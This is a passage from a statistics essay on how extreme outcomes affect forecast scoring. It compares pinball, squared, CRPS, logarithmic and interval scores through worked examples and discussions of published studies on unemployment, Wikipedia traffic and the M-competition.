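Suppose a shop sells 10 units every day except one, when it sells 1,000, and a model forecasts today's sales as b × yesterday's. On an ordinary day, b should be 1. The day of the spike adds the point (10, 1000), which has little effect on median regression. The day after adds (1000, 10), where the ratio of today's sales to yesterday's is 0.01 and the weight is 1,000, compared with a weight of 10 for each ordinary pair of days.

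With 98 ordinary pairs, the median-regression slope is 0.01, so the model forecasts 0.1 after a day with sales of 10. With 100 ordinary pairs, the slope is 1 and the forecast is correct. The least-squares slope is about 0.03 in both cases, and even 1,000 ordinary pairs raise it to only 0.11. Pinball loss therefore helps only once the shop has more than three months of ordinary data to outweigh a single spike.

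This example exaggerates the problem, because a model with a constant could forecast 10 every day. But in practice, spikes often appear both as outcomes and as lagged inputs, so a forecaster cannot assume that pinball loss will limit their influence. This is also a reason to inspect a model's lagged inputs as well as the outcomes.

### Unemployment forecasts after the COVID-19 outbreak

The pandemic produced extreme outcomes and extreme predictors at the same time. The US unemployment rate rose by more than ten percentage points in April 2020, and many other economic series moved far outside their usual range. The forecasts by Chi and colleagues for this period therefore tested robustness to both kinds of extreme value, and they stayed stable under pinball loss but became erratic under squared loss.

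Chi and colleagues fitted neural networks with at most two hidden layers to data from 1960 onwards, using pinball loss at seven quantile levels from 0.05 to 0.95. They added a shrinkage penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. This pulls the forecasts towards a constant and keeps the model from fitting noise. They chose the network size and penalty strength based on forecast accuracy for 1980 to 1999, then kept both fixed from 2000 on.

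Chi and colleagues attribute the different behaviour after the outbreak to the two losses. But their chart labels the squared-loss forecast "OLS" (ordinary least squares), which normally means a fit without a penalty, and the paper does not state how much shrinkage, if any, this forecast had. The forecast may still have been penalised, because the candidate settings included squared error with the same range of penalties as the quantile models.

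If it did not, the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of shrinkage, and the paper's other results show that shrinkage has a large effect. Without shrinkage, the quantile forecasts are also too volatile. The next table gives their average pinball loss from 2000 on, in the paper's scaled units. The middle column is for models with enough shrinkage to cut the variance of their fitted forecasts to about a fifth of its maximum.

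| Quantile level | Constant forecast | Strong shrinkage | No shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 81.2 |
| 0.95 | 95.6 | 68.1 | 124.2 |

With the same loss function, removing the shrinkage raises the loss by 60% at the median and by 82% at the 0.95-quantile. Part of this increase reflects the network's flexibility, since the increase at the median is only about 22% for a purely linear version.

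A forecast can also be stable without being accurate. A constant forecast is perfectly stable, and strong shrinkage moves every forecast toward a constant. At the median, the improvement over the constant forecast is 3.2 with a standard error of 2.5, so it could easily be due to chance. The improvement at the 0.95-quantile is 27.5 with a standard error of 12.3, which is better evidence that the model had captured something useful about the risk of rising unemployment.

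There is still good reason to think that the loss contributed to the difference. Squared loss grows much faster with the error than pinball loss does, so a month like April 2020 can far more easily outweigh a penalty chosen in calmer times. A clean test would fit the same network under both losses, choose each penalty by the same procedure, and report the errors of both forecasts during and after 2020. Using the same numerical penalty for both models would not be enough, because the two losses have different units.

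### Training one forecaster under several losses

Some recent developers of neural forecasters have stopped using squared loss for training. *MoHETS* (2026) describes a model that sends each piece of input to some of its several specialised subnetworks, or experts. Training adjusts the network in small steps. Under squared loss, each observation's influence on a step is proportional to its error, so one spike can dominate the step and, in this design, may disrupt the training of particular experts. *MoHETS* instead uses Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

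Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) directly compare training losses in *TailedTS*. They collected hourly page views for about three million Wikipedia pages in 2024. Roughly 5% of pages account for more than 70% of views, and news events can cause sudden spikes. The researchers trained the same kind of autoregression with five different losses. They trained on data from 1 to 17 January, used the following week to choose settings such as the quantile level, and tested on data from 25 to 31 January.

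The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) for the test week. The columns group pages by total views in January.

| Training loss | 100 to 999 views | 1,000 to 9,999 views | 10,000 to 99,999 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2.39 | 37.06 | 1,163 |
| Absolute | 2.53 | 10.91 | 142 |
| Pinball, τ = 0.3 | 2.64 | 10.76 | 132 |
| Huber | 2.31 | 10.35 | 140 |
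| Square root of absolute error | 2.32 | 10.03 | 129 |

On the busiest pages, the model trained with squared loss has about eight times the error of the model trained with absolute error, even though the test measure is based on squared error and should favour forecasts of the mean. On the training data, least squares must have the lowest squared error of any linear model of this form, but its coefficients fitted the spikes of early January and worked badly in the test week. The other losses target a quantity other than the mean, but the models trained with them had such reliable coefficient estimates by comparison that their forecasts came closer to the mean than those of least squares.

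On the least-viewed pages, squared loss does slightly better than absolute error and pinball loss, and only Huber loss and the square-root loss improve on it. *TailedTS* nevertheless reports in its abstract that robust losses give consistent gains at all levels of traffic.

The size of the gap on the busiest pages is also uncertain. A page with 10,000 to 99,999 views in January averages between 13 and 134 views an hour, so an error of 1,163 is many times the normal traffic. A few enormous errors probably account for most of it. The results come from one training period and one test week, and a week with different spikes could give a very different ratio.

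Chen and colleagues chose τ = 0.3 because it performed well in the validation week, not because anyone needed the 0.3-quantile of page views. They also report average percentage error, which favours low forecasts, as the forecasters in Gneiting's simulation found. On the busiest pages, this error falls from 468% with squared loss to 148% with pinball loss, and part of that improvement may come from forecasting lower.

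Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on four widely used datasets and found much smaller differences. The table again shows root mean squared error in each dataset's own units.

| Dataset | Squared | Absolute | Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 230.76 | 220.22 | 236.87 |
| Road traffic | 0.0168 | 0.0179 | 0.0167 |
| Air quality | 11.35 | 10.64 | 11.26 |
| Weather | 4.079 | 4.253 | 4.541 |

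Training with absolute error (proportional to pinball loss at the median) instead of squared loss reduces the error by about 5% for electricity and 6% for air quality, but increases it by about 7% for road traffic and 4% for weather. According to Chen and colleagues, all four datasets have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so heavy tails alone do not determine which training loss will work best. A forecaster who needs the mean can reasonably try several training losses, provided that they choose between them on separate data, using a loss that is consistent for the mean.

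## Ranking two forecasts when an extreme outcome occurs

Forecasters usually choose between two fitted models by comparing their average scores on the same outcomes. The ranking depends only on the score difference, which is one forecast's loss minus the other's on each outcome. An extreme outcome makes both losses large, but it affects the ranking only to the extent that it makes one larger than the other.

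### The score difference on one outcome

Take two forecasts, a and b, with a below b, and an outcome y above both. Under squared loss, the loss of a minus the loss of b is

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = (b − a) × (2y − a − b)

This is positive, so the outcome counts in favour of b, and it grows without limit as y rises. Under pinball loss, the difference is

τ × (y − a) − τ × (y − b) = τ × (b − a)

and y has dropped out. Both forecasts may miss by a huge distance, but a always misses by exactly b − a more than b does.

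If the outcome is below both forecasts, the same steps give a pinball difference of −(1 − τ) × (b − a), which favours a. Between the two forecasts, the difference is y − τa − (1 − τ)b, which rises in a straight line from one of these values to the other. It changes sign at τa + (1 − τ)b, a point that *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) also derives, for forecasts of a low quantile of investment returns. Whatever the outcome, the pinball difference is therefore never larger in size than

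max(τ, 1 − τ) × (b − a)

The table shows the differences for forecasts of 10 and 14. Positive numbers favour the forecast of 14.

| Outcome | Squared loss | Pinball loss, τ = 0.5 | Pinball loss, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −96 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | −16 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 14 | 16 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 704 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 7,904 | 2 | 3.6 |

An outcome of 1,000 affects the ranking as much as 494 outcomes of 10 under squared loss, but only as much as one outcome of 10 under pinball loss with τ = 0.5.

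### Ten outcomes, one of them extreme

Suppose forecaster A predicts 10 every day for ten days and forecaster B predicts 14. The outcome is 10 on the first nine days and 100 on the last.

| Loss | A's average | B's average | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 810 | 754 | B |
| Pinball, τ = 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.1 | A |
| Pinball, τ = 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | Tie |
| Pinball, τ = 0.95 | 8.55 | 8.35 | B |

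Forecast A is exactly right on nine of the ten days but has a higher total squared loss than forecast B. A's loss is lower by 9 × 16 = 144 over those nine days, but B's is lower by 704 on the last day. For a last-day outcome of y, B's loss that day is lower by 8y − 96, so B has the lower total whenever y is above 30.

Under pinball loss with τ = 0.5, A's loss is 2 lower than B's on each of the nine ordinary days and 2 higher on the last day. A's total loss is 16 lower than B's, and the difference would be the same if the last outcome were a million.

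Squared loss correctly ranks B ahead of A as a forecast of the mean, because the mean of the ten outcomes is 19 and B's forecast of 14 is closer to it than A's forecast of 10. For a forecast that never changes, the average squared loss equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance between the forecast and their mean. That gives 729 + 81 = 810 for A and 729 + 25 = 754 for B. If the outcomes are daily sales and someone needs the ten-day total, B is also closer, since A's forecasts add up to 100 and B's to 140, while actual sales were 190. But if the 100 is a typing error for 10, A's forecast was right every time, and B ranks ahead under squared loss only because of the error.

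The results at the higher quantile levels depend on how many outcomes lie above and below the two forecasts. When no outcome lies between two constant forecasts a < b, each outcome above them adds τ × (b − a) more loss to a than to b, and each outcome below them adds (1 − τ) × (b − a) more to b than to a. The higher forecast therefore has the lower total loss if more than a share 1 − τ of the outcomes lie above both. Here one tenth of the outcomes do. At τ = 0.9 the forecasts tie, and 10 and 14 are both valid 0.9-quantiles of the ten outcomes. At τ = 0.95 the required share is only one twentieth, so the higher forecast has the lower loss.

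Pinball loss thus limits how much an outlier's size affects the ranking, but the outlier's presence can still change it. With τ = 0.5, at least six of the ten outcomes would have to be above 14 for B to win. With τ = 0.99, an outcome above both forecasts counts 99 times as much as one below, so a single typing error among 50 outcomes is enough for B to win. The quantile's breakdown point therefore applies to rankings as well as to estimates.

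### A bet and an investment

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference between the two losses through the decisions people base on a forecast. If people act only when the forecast is above a threshold of, say, 12, then A's followers never act and B's followers act every day.

For a quantile, the action is a bet that the outcome will exceed 12. The bettor loses a stake of 1 if it does not, and wins a fixed amount if it does, no matter how far it exceeds 12. The bet is profitable on average when the τ-quantile is above 12, where τ is the net win divided by the sum of the net win and the stake. With even bets (τ = 0.5), B's followers lose 1 nine times and win 1 once over the ten days, so they end up 8 worse off than A's followers. They break even if a win pays 9 (τ = 0.9) and are 10 better off if it pays 19 (τ = 0.95).

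For the mean, the decision is whether to make an investment that costs 12 and returns the outcome. Investors who follow B lose 2 on each of the first nine days and gain 88 on the last, for a total profit of 70. If the last outcome were 1,000, their profit would be 970. An investor should therefore care about the size of the extreme outcome.

Ehm and colleagues prove that, apart from technical exceptions, every consistent score for a quantile or the mean is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each threshold. Each elementary score is proportional to how much worse someone does by acting on the forecast than by knowing the outcome in advance. It is zero unless the threshold lies between the forecast and the outcome. When the threshold does lie between them, the elementary score for the τ-quantile is either τ or 1 − τ, whereas the one for the mean is proportional to the distance between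 the outcome and the threshold.

This also explains why the difference in pinball loss between two forecasts is capped. Forecasts a and b, with a < b, lead to different decisions only at thresholds between them. Both pinball loss and squared loss weight all thresholds equally. Under pinball loss, the difference at each threshold is at most max(τ, 1 − τ), so the total is at most max(τ, 1 − τ) × (b − a). Under squared loss, the difference at each threshold grows as the outcome becomes more extreme.

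### Other scores for the mean

A forecaster who needs the mean might hope to find another consistent score that avoids the problem. Gneiting reviews a result by Leonard Savage from 1971 that rules this out. Under mild smoothness conditions, every consistent score for the mean has the form

S(q, y) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q) × (y − q)

where φ (phi) is a convex function, meaning one whose slope φ′ never decreases. Statisticians call such scores Bregman functions. Squared loss is the case φ(t) = t². In the difference between the scores of a and b, the term φ(y) cancels, which leaves

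(φ′(b) − φ′(a)) × y + a term that does not depend on y

If the score is strictly consistent, φ′ is larger at b than at a, so the score difference grows linearly with y, without limit. This holds however fast or slowly the score itself grows. For example, Ehm and colleagues discuss a family introduced by Andrew Patton that includes scores that grow exponentially with the outcome, but the differences between these scores grow only linearly.

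For constant forecasts, the average difference in a Bregman score depends on the outcomes only through their mean. Any Bregman score therefore ranks A and B by which side of a dividing line the mean falls on, and the choice of score only affects where that line is. The table compares squared loss with two alternatives from Gneiting: the score with an exponent of 1.1 from the five-number example, and QLIKE, y/q − log(y/q) − 1, which is half the Gamma deviance from the insurance example.

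| Score for the mean | Value of the mean above which B wins | Last outcome above which B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 12 | 30 |
| Exponent 1.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 |
| QLIKE | 11.8 | 27.8 |

Both alternatives need a slightly smaller outlier than squared loss does to put B ahead.

Losses that depend only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, such as QLIKE, can still help when outcomes vary in size. Suppose that forecasts for a small product are 10 and 14 and its sales are 50, while forecasts for a large product are 1,000 and 1,400 and its sales are 5,000. The difference in squared loss between the two forecasts is 304 for the small product and 3,040,000 for the large one, so the large product almost entirely determines the ranking. The difference in QLIKE is 1.09 for both products. QLIKE therefore reduces the influence of extreme outcomes when the forecasts are large too, but not the influence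 of an outlier that surprises both forecasters.

Changing the score can also change the ranking for reasons unrelated to outliers, because each score weights the thresholds differently. Ehm and colleagues compared two surveys' forecasts of US consumer price inflation over 129 quarters from 1982 to 2014. Professional forecasters did better at low thresholds and the Michigan survey of consumers did better at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were closer during a run of high inflation that lasted until 1992. The ranking would therefore depend on which thresholds the score emphasises, but the evidence for either ranking is weak, since the margin of error included zero at every threshold.

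### Other scores for a quantile

Quantiles have a corresponding family of scores, which statisticians call generalised piecewise linear. They apply an increasing function g to the forecast and the outcome before taking the pinball loss:

S(q, y) = τ × (g(y) − g(q)) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) × (g(q) − g(y)) if y is below q

When the outcome is above both forecasts, g(y) cancels, so the score difference is τ × (g(b) − g(a)), which again does not depend on the outcome. The cap on the size of this difference becomes max(τ, 1 − τ) × (g(b) − g(a)).

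Cubing is one possible choice of g, and the five-number example showed that it produces far larger losses than squared loss does. But with τ = 0.5, A's loss for forecasting 10 minus B's loss for forecasting 14 is 872 for every outcome above 14, however extreme, and −872 for each outcome of 10. A still beats B, because nine days favor A and only one favors B. Linear growth therefore doesn't explain why the ranking is robust, just as it doesn't explain why the fit is robust.

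### Extreme forecasts

The cap is proportional to the gap between the two forecasts, and nothing limits that gap. An extreme forecast can therefore add any amount to its forecaster's loss. Suppose all ten outcomes are 10, B again forecasts 14 every day, and a third forecaster, C, forecasts 10 on nine days and 1,000 on the tenth because of a software fault. With τ = 0.5, B's average loss is 2 and C's is 49.5. C would score worse than B with any forecast above 50 on the tenth day.

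Penalising C is reasonable, since a user who relied on the forecast of 1,000 could have suffered a large loss. But if the fault is a one-off and the aim is to find the better forecasting method, a single case has decided the comparison.

A bounded g removes this effect as well. For outcomes and forecasts that are never negative, one example is

g(t) = t / (t + 10)

which rises from 0 towards 1. The loss with τ = 0.5 can then never exceed 0.5, and C wins with an average of 0.025 against 0.042 for B. The score is still consistent for the median. The drawback is that it almost ignores differences between large forecasts. Moving a forecast from 1,000 to 2,000 changes g by 0.005, whereas moving it from 10 to 14 changes g by 0.083. A shop that sometimes sells thousands of units would find this score of little use, and the constant 10 in the formula is an arbitrary choice.

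Extreme forecasts often follow extreme outcomes. Suppose two models forecast today's sales as 0.9 and 1 times yesterday's, and sales are 10 every day except for one day when they are 1,000. On ordinary days and on the day of the spike, the forecasts are 9 and 10, so pinball loss with τ = 0.5 favours the second model by 0.5. On the day after the spike, the forecasts are 900 and 1,000 but sales are back to 10, so pinball loss favours the first model by 50. The second model needs 100 ordinary days to make up this difference, compared with 188,000 under squared loss. Pinball loss limits the effect of the spike on the day it happens, but the spike also affects the next day's scores by inflating the forecasts.

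Ehm and Krüger test whether one forecast is better than another under every consistent score. For forecasts of the mean, they assume that the fourth power of the forecast error has a bounded average, but they need no such condition on the errors for quantiles. In both cases, they restrict how often the forecasts themselves take extreme values.

### Average scores, ratios and skill scores

The average pinball loss has no cap, even though the pinball difference does. In the ten-day example with τ = 0.5, the outlier accounts for all of A's loss and 70% of B's. The next table shows what happens as the last outcome increases.

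| Last outcome | A's average pinball loss | B's average pinball loss | B minus A | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 49.5 | 51.1 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 499.5 | 501.1 | 1.6 | 0.997 |

The outlier adds the same amount to both averages, so their difference stays at 1.6 but their ratio approaches 1. Many forecasters report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of a forecast's average loss to that of a reference forecast. With B as the reference, A's skill score falls from 76% to 26%, 3% and 0.3% down the table, even though A's forecasts and its lead over B stay the same. A reader who saw only the last figure would conclude that the two forecasters were equally good.

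Under squared loss, the ratio of A's average loss to B's also moves toward 1 as the outlier grows. It is 1.07 with an outlier of 100 and 1.008 with an outlier of 1,000, even though the difference in B's favour grows from 56 to 776. Reporting the difference alongside any ratio is therefore safer. In their unemployment tables, Chi and colleagues report each model's average loss as a difference from that of a constant forecast.

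*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) uses "robust" in a stricter sense than usual, for a score that stays bounded as the outcome grows. Pinball loss is not robust in this sense, and neither is any strictly consistent score for the mean that applies to outcomes of unlimited size, but a quantile score with a bounded g is. The stricter sense matters to someone who uses the average score by itself, for instance to check whether a model's performance has got worse since last year, because one extreme outcome can make a good model appear to have deteriorated. The weaker property that pinball loss does have is enough for judging which of two models is better.

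### Outcomes without a finite mean

The expected pinball loss is infinite when the tails are heavy enough, as with the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. *Support Vector Machines for Additive Models* (2010) points out that every available forecast can then have an infinite expected loss. In that case, expected loss can't identify the best forecast, although the distribution still has a median and other quantiles.

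The solution is to work with score differences. Statisticians subtract the loss of a fixed forecast, usually 0, from the pinball loss. For a positive forecast q, this modified loss is

(1 − τ) × q if y is below 0, (1 − τ) × q − y if y is between 0 and q, and −τ × q if y is above q

so it never exceeds max(τ, 1 − τ) × q in size. The subtracted term does not depend on q and therefore cannot affect which forecast is best. *Universal Consistency and Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2017) traces the idea to work by Peter Huber in 1967.

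Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs*, prove that the correct quantile still minimises the expected modified loss when the outcome has no finite mean. Their forecasts may depend on predictors. Here too, the result allows extreme outcomes but limits extreme forecasts, since both the forecasts and the true quantile must have a finite average size.

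The expected difference is also easy to calculate. The slope of the expected pinball loss at a forecast t is F(t) − τ, as shown earlier. Adding up this slope from a to b gives

expected loss of b − expected loss of a = ∫ (F(t) − τ) dt, taken from a to b

F(t) is a probability, so the integral is finite for any distribution. In the ten-day example, F(t) is 0.9 between 10 and 14, and with τ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, as in the table. For a Cauchy distribution with median 0 and scale 1, forecasting 1 instead of the median raises the loss by an average of 0.14. Both forecasts have an infinite expected loss, but over a long series of independent outcomes, the average difference between their losses approaches about 0.14.

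Subtracting the loss of a zero forecast helps less with squared loss than with pinball loss. The difference is q² − 2qy, and its expected value exists only if the outcome has a finite mean. The subtraction still helps, because the expected squared loss itself also requires a finite variance. The expected difference therefore exists when the tail index is between 1 and 2, but not for the Cauchy distribution. With Cauchy outcomes, a forecast of 1 has a lower average squared loss than a forecast of 0 whenever the average outcome is above 0.5. The average of many Cauchy outcomes is as variable as a single outcome, so the probability of this is 35% whether there are ten outcomes or ten million.

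Even when the pinball difference exists, a small difference does not guarantee that two forecasts are close. *On the Connection between $L_p$ and Risk Consistency and its Implications* (2023) proves that forecasts can approach the smallest possible expected modified loss without approaching the true quantile in average distance. This can happen when the outcome is extremely spread out in rare situations, because a large forecast error there hardly changes the share of outcomes below the forecast. Suppose the outcome has a Cauchy distribution with median 0 and a scale of 10,000 in one case in a hundred. A forecast that is 100 above the median in those cases and equal to it in all others is off by 1 on average, but its expected modified loss is only about 0.0016 above the minimum. If the scale is always 1, being off by 1 in every case raises the expected loss by 0.14. The paper shows that the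 problem disappears if the outcome has at least some fixed probability of falling within a fixed distance of the quantile on each side, and no probability of equalling it exactly. Cauchy errors satisfy this condition as long as their scale is the same in every case.

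## Averaging scores over quantile levels and over series

Forecasters often report many quantiles for hundreds or thousands of series, and anyone who ranks the forecasters has to combine the pinball losses into one number. Averaging over quantile levels still limits how far one extreme outcome can shift a ranking, but a series with very large values can dominate an average over series, just as an outlier does.

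### From single quantiles to a whole distribution

The simplest method is to add up the losses. Suppose a forecaster gives 8, 12 and 18 as the 0.1-, 0.5- and 0.9-quantiles of tomorrow's sales, and the outcome is 100. The pinball losses are 9.2, 44 and 73.8, which total 127. Each loss is consistent for its own quantile, so the forecaster minimises the expected total by reporting all three quantiles honestly.

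Epidemiologists usually describe the same calculation in terms of intervals. The range from 8 to 18 is an 80% prediction interval, meaning that the outcome should fall inside it with probability 0.8. If α (alpha) is the probability of falling outside, here 0.2, the interval score is

interval score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the interval

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval. In the example, the score is 10 + 10 × 82 = 830. This equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the ends of the interval (9.2 + 73.8 = 83).

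*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) combines the median and several intervals into a weighted interval score. With the standard weights, this score equals twice the pinball loss, averaged over all the reported levels. For the three quantiles above, the score is 2 × 127/3 = 84.7. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many research teams, asks for 23 quantiles, which make up the median and 11 intervals. Epidemic forecasters still use those 11 intervals, for instance in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026).

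With more and more evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y at or below x])² dx

where 1[y at or below x] is again 1 if true and 0 if not. If F has a finite mean, the CRPS also equals

average distance from y to a random draw from F − half the average distance between two random draws from F

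A forecaster who puts all the probability on one number has no spread to subtract, so the CRPS is then simply the absolute error.

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) points out that researchers chose equal weights because the result approximates the CRPS, not because they match any public health decision. A hospital that should plan for the 0.95-quantile, given its costs, would learn more from the pinball loss at that level. The Hub's levels are also slightly denser near 0 and 1, so the tail quantiles, which are the hardest to estimate robustly, get slightly more weight than in the CRPS.

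### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the CRPS is the logarithmic score, −log f(y), where f is the density of the forecast distribution. Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithmic score is

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ + a constant

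so it contains the squared error. If two forecasters both use the same σ throughout, the logarithmic score ranks them exactly as squared loss ranks their means.

The table compares the two scores for forecasts centred on 0. The normal forecast has standard deviation 1, the Laplace forecast has scale 1 and the Student t forecast has 3 degrees of freedom.

| Outcome | CRPS, normal | Log score, normal | Log score, Laplace | Log score, Student t |
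|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 13.4 | 5.69 | 5.47 |
| 10 | 9.44 | 50.9 | 10.7 | 8.07 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 5,001 | 100.7 | 17.2 |

The logarithmic score grows quadratically only because the normal density falls so quickly. With a Laplace forecast it grows linearly, and with a Student t forecast it grows more slowly than the CRPS. A forecaster whose distribution allows for occasional extremes therefore receives a small penalty when one occurs.

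David Bolin and Jonas Wallin formalise this comparison in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. They measure a score's sensitivity to outliers by which power of the outcome it grows with. For normal forecasts, this power is 2 for the logarithmic score and 1 for the CRPS, while for Laplace forecasts it is 1 for both. The CRPS is therefore less sensitive than the logarithmic score when forecasts are normal, but it isn't robust in their stricter sense, which requires a bounded score.

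*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) rescored published entries from the M5 competition, in which teams forecast nine quantiles of Walmart sales. The logarithmic score favoured teams whose forecasts had a high variance, while the CRPS favoured those with a low variance. This is consistent with the logarithmic score's heavy penalty for forecasts that give almost no probability to what happens. But the researchers first had to turn the nine quantiles into a full density, and the logarithmic score of an extreme outcome depends on how they filled in the tails.

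### Growing scores and stable rankings

The previous section showed that the difference in pinball loss between two forecasts has a cap. The CRPS of each forecast grows without limit as the outcome becomes more extreme, but both grow at the same rate, so their difference can still be capped. The CRPS difference is at most twice the average of the pinball caps over all quantile levels, which is finite whenever both forecasts have finite means.

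An example from Bracher and colleagues shows the effect. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. Both are negative binomial distributions, which are often used for counts. The first row of the table gives their results for an observed count of 190, and the second applies the same formulas to a count of 1,900.

| Observed count | Weighted interval score of F | Weighted interval score of G | G's lead on this score | F's lead on the log score |
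|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 103.9 | 87.8 | 16.1 | 0.32 |
| 1,900 | 1,813.9 | 1,797.8 | 16.1 | 78 |

A count of 190 is above every quantile that either forecaster reports, so each further case adds 1 to both interval scores and G's lead stays at 16.1. F does better under the logarithmic score because its wider distribution gives a count of 190 a slightly higher probability, and F's lead grows as the count rises.

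Bracher and colleagues think G was arguably the more useful forecast. A hospital that planned for the 0.95-quantile would have prepared 128 beds under G and 118 under F, but it needed 190. They add that the logarithmic score may be the better choice if a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

### Two models and two outcomes

Bolin and Wallin give an example in which both scores appear to choose the wrong model. Two models forecast Y₁ and Y₂, whose outcomes are 0 and 0.5. Both models give Y₁ a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is 0.01 in the narrow model and 0.1 in the wide model. For Y₂, the narrow model has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the wide model has 4.9 and 0.85. Lower scores in the table are better.

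| | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁ | 0.002 | 0.02 | −3.69 | −1.38 |
| Y₂ | 4.05 | 3.92 | 16.5 | 14.15 |
| Average | 2.02 | 1.97 | 6.42 | 6.38 |

The narrow model is much better for Y₁ and both models are badly wrong about Y₂, yet the wide model has the lower average on both scores. Bolin and Wallin present this as a problem of sensitivity to outliers. They are right about the logarithmic score, where the wide model has the lower average only because Y₂ is more than five standard deviations from either mean. If Y₂ had been 0.6 instead of 0.5, the narrow model would have had the lower average.

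The wide model wins on the CRPS, by contrast, because the forecasts for Y₂ are on a much larger scale than those for Y₁. The narrow model's intervals for Y₁ are ten times narrower than the wide model's, but this gives it an advantage of only 0.02 in the units of the outcome. The wide model's advantage on Y₂ is 0.13, and it would still be 0.13 if Y₂ were −1,000. The result does not need an outlier, since the wide model would also win if Y₂ were 4.6, only half a standard deviation below the narrow model's mean.

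### A bounded version of the CRPS

Bolin and Wallin propose a robust CRPS for users who want the score itself to stay bounded. It caps every distance in the CRPS at a constant c and is still proper. With c = 2 and a standard normal forecast, outcomes of 5 and 100 both score 1.49.

They tested the bounded scores on simulated spatial data, where each model predicted the value at each of 100 locations from the values at the others. Adding a large random error to one location made selecting the wrong model more likely with every score, but the increase was smaller with the bounded scores. With no outlier, bounding made little difference, partly because c was high compared with most of the forecasts' standard deviations.

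Because c is a fixed distance, the score works poorly when outcomes differ widely in spread. If c is 2, an error of 1 counts in full even where the standard deviation is 0.01, which makes such an error extremely improbable. Where the standard deviation is 50, almost every error exceeds c and the score barely distinguishes good forecasts from bad. Ideally c would grow with the true spread of each outcome, but nobody knows that spread in advance. Bolin and Wallin suggest taking c from a reference forecast as a practical compromise, though they consider this problematic too. They knew of no proper score that protects against outliers relative to each outcome's own spread.

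### Large series as outliers

Suppose a model forecasts ten series, with errors of 1 on nine of them and 100 on the tenth, perhaps because the tenth records a whole region's sales and the others record single shops. The tenth series accounts for 99.9% of the total squared loss (10,000 of 10,009) and 92% of the total absolute error (100 of 109).

A rival model that doubles the errors on all nine small series can still get the better average score. Under squared loss, cutting the error on the large series from 100 to 99.8 is enough. Under absolute error, that error has to fall below 91. Absolute error and pinball loss therefore reduce the large series' influence considerably, but they do not solve the problem. Two models' forecasts usually differ more on a series with large values, which raises the cap on the difference between their pinball losses.

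This happened in the M-competition, a comparison of forecasting methods on 1,001 series that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982. In *A tale of forecasting 1001 series*, Zellner (1986) claimed that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) reports that Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five series dominated the ranking, while the other 996 had little effect on it.

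In the same year, Fildes and Makridakis reached a similar conclusion in *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988). They attributed good performance on mean squared error solely to a small number of series and to the effects of scale. Chatfield later wrote that averaging raw mean squared errors across series "can be disastrous" and that readers should disregard the competition's results on that measure. His commentary appeared with Armstrong and Collopy's reply, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992). He did not object to squared error for a single series, but he required that changing one series from dollars to pounds not alter the comparison of methods. Averages of raw squared error and of raw pinball loss both fail this requirement.

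Armstrong and Collopy measured how unstable such rankings are. They drew five groups of about 20 series each from the annual data and five from the quarterly data, ranked 11 or 13 forecasting methods within each group, and checked how well the rankings agreed. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical, was 0.20 for root mean squared error, 0.50 for mean absolute percentage error, and 0.70 for the share of series on which a method beat a forecast of no change. They estimated that a ranking by root mean squared error needs 170 series to be as reliable as a ranking by that share with 18.

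These figures do not show how much of the instability comes from squaring and how much from scale, because the study did not include plain absolute error. A ranking based on counting wins can also be stable but ignore the size of each win, which may matter.

### Dividing by each series' past changes

One remedy is to divide each series' loss by a measure of its normal size. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed dividing by the average error that a naive method made on past data. If the naive forecast repeats the last value, this gives

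scaled pinball loss = average pinball loss in the test period / average absolute change between successive past values

In the example with ten series, if the large series also changed 100 times as much in the past, each series now contributes a tenth of the total. The divisor is fixed before the outcomes are known, so the score remains consistent for the quantile.

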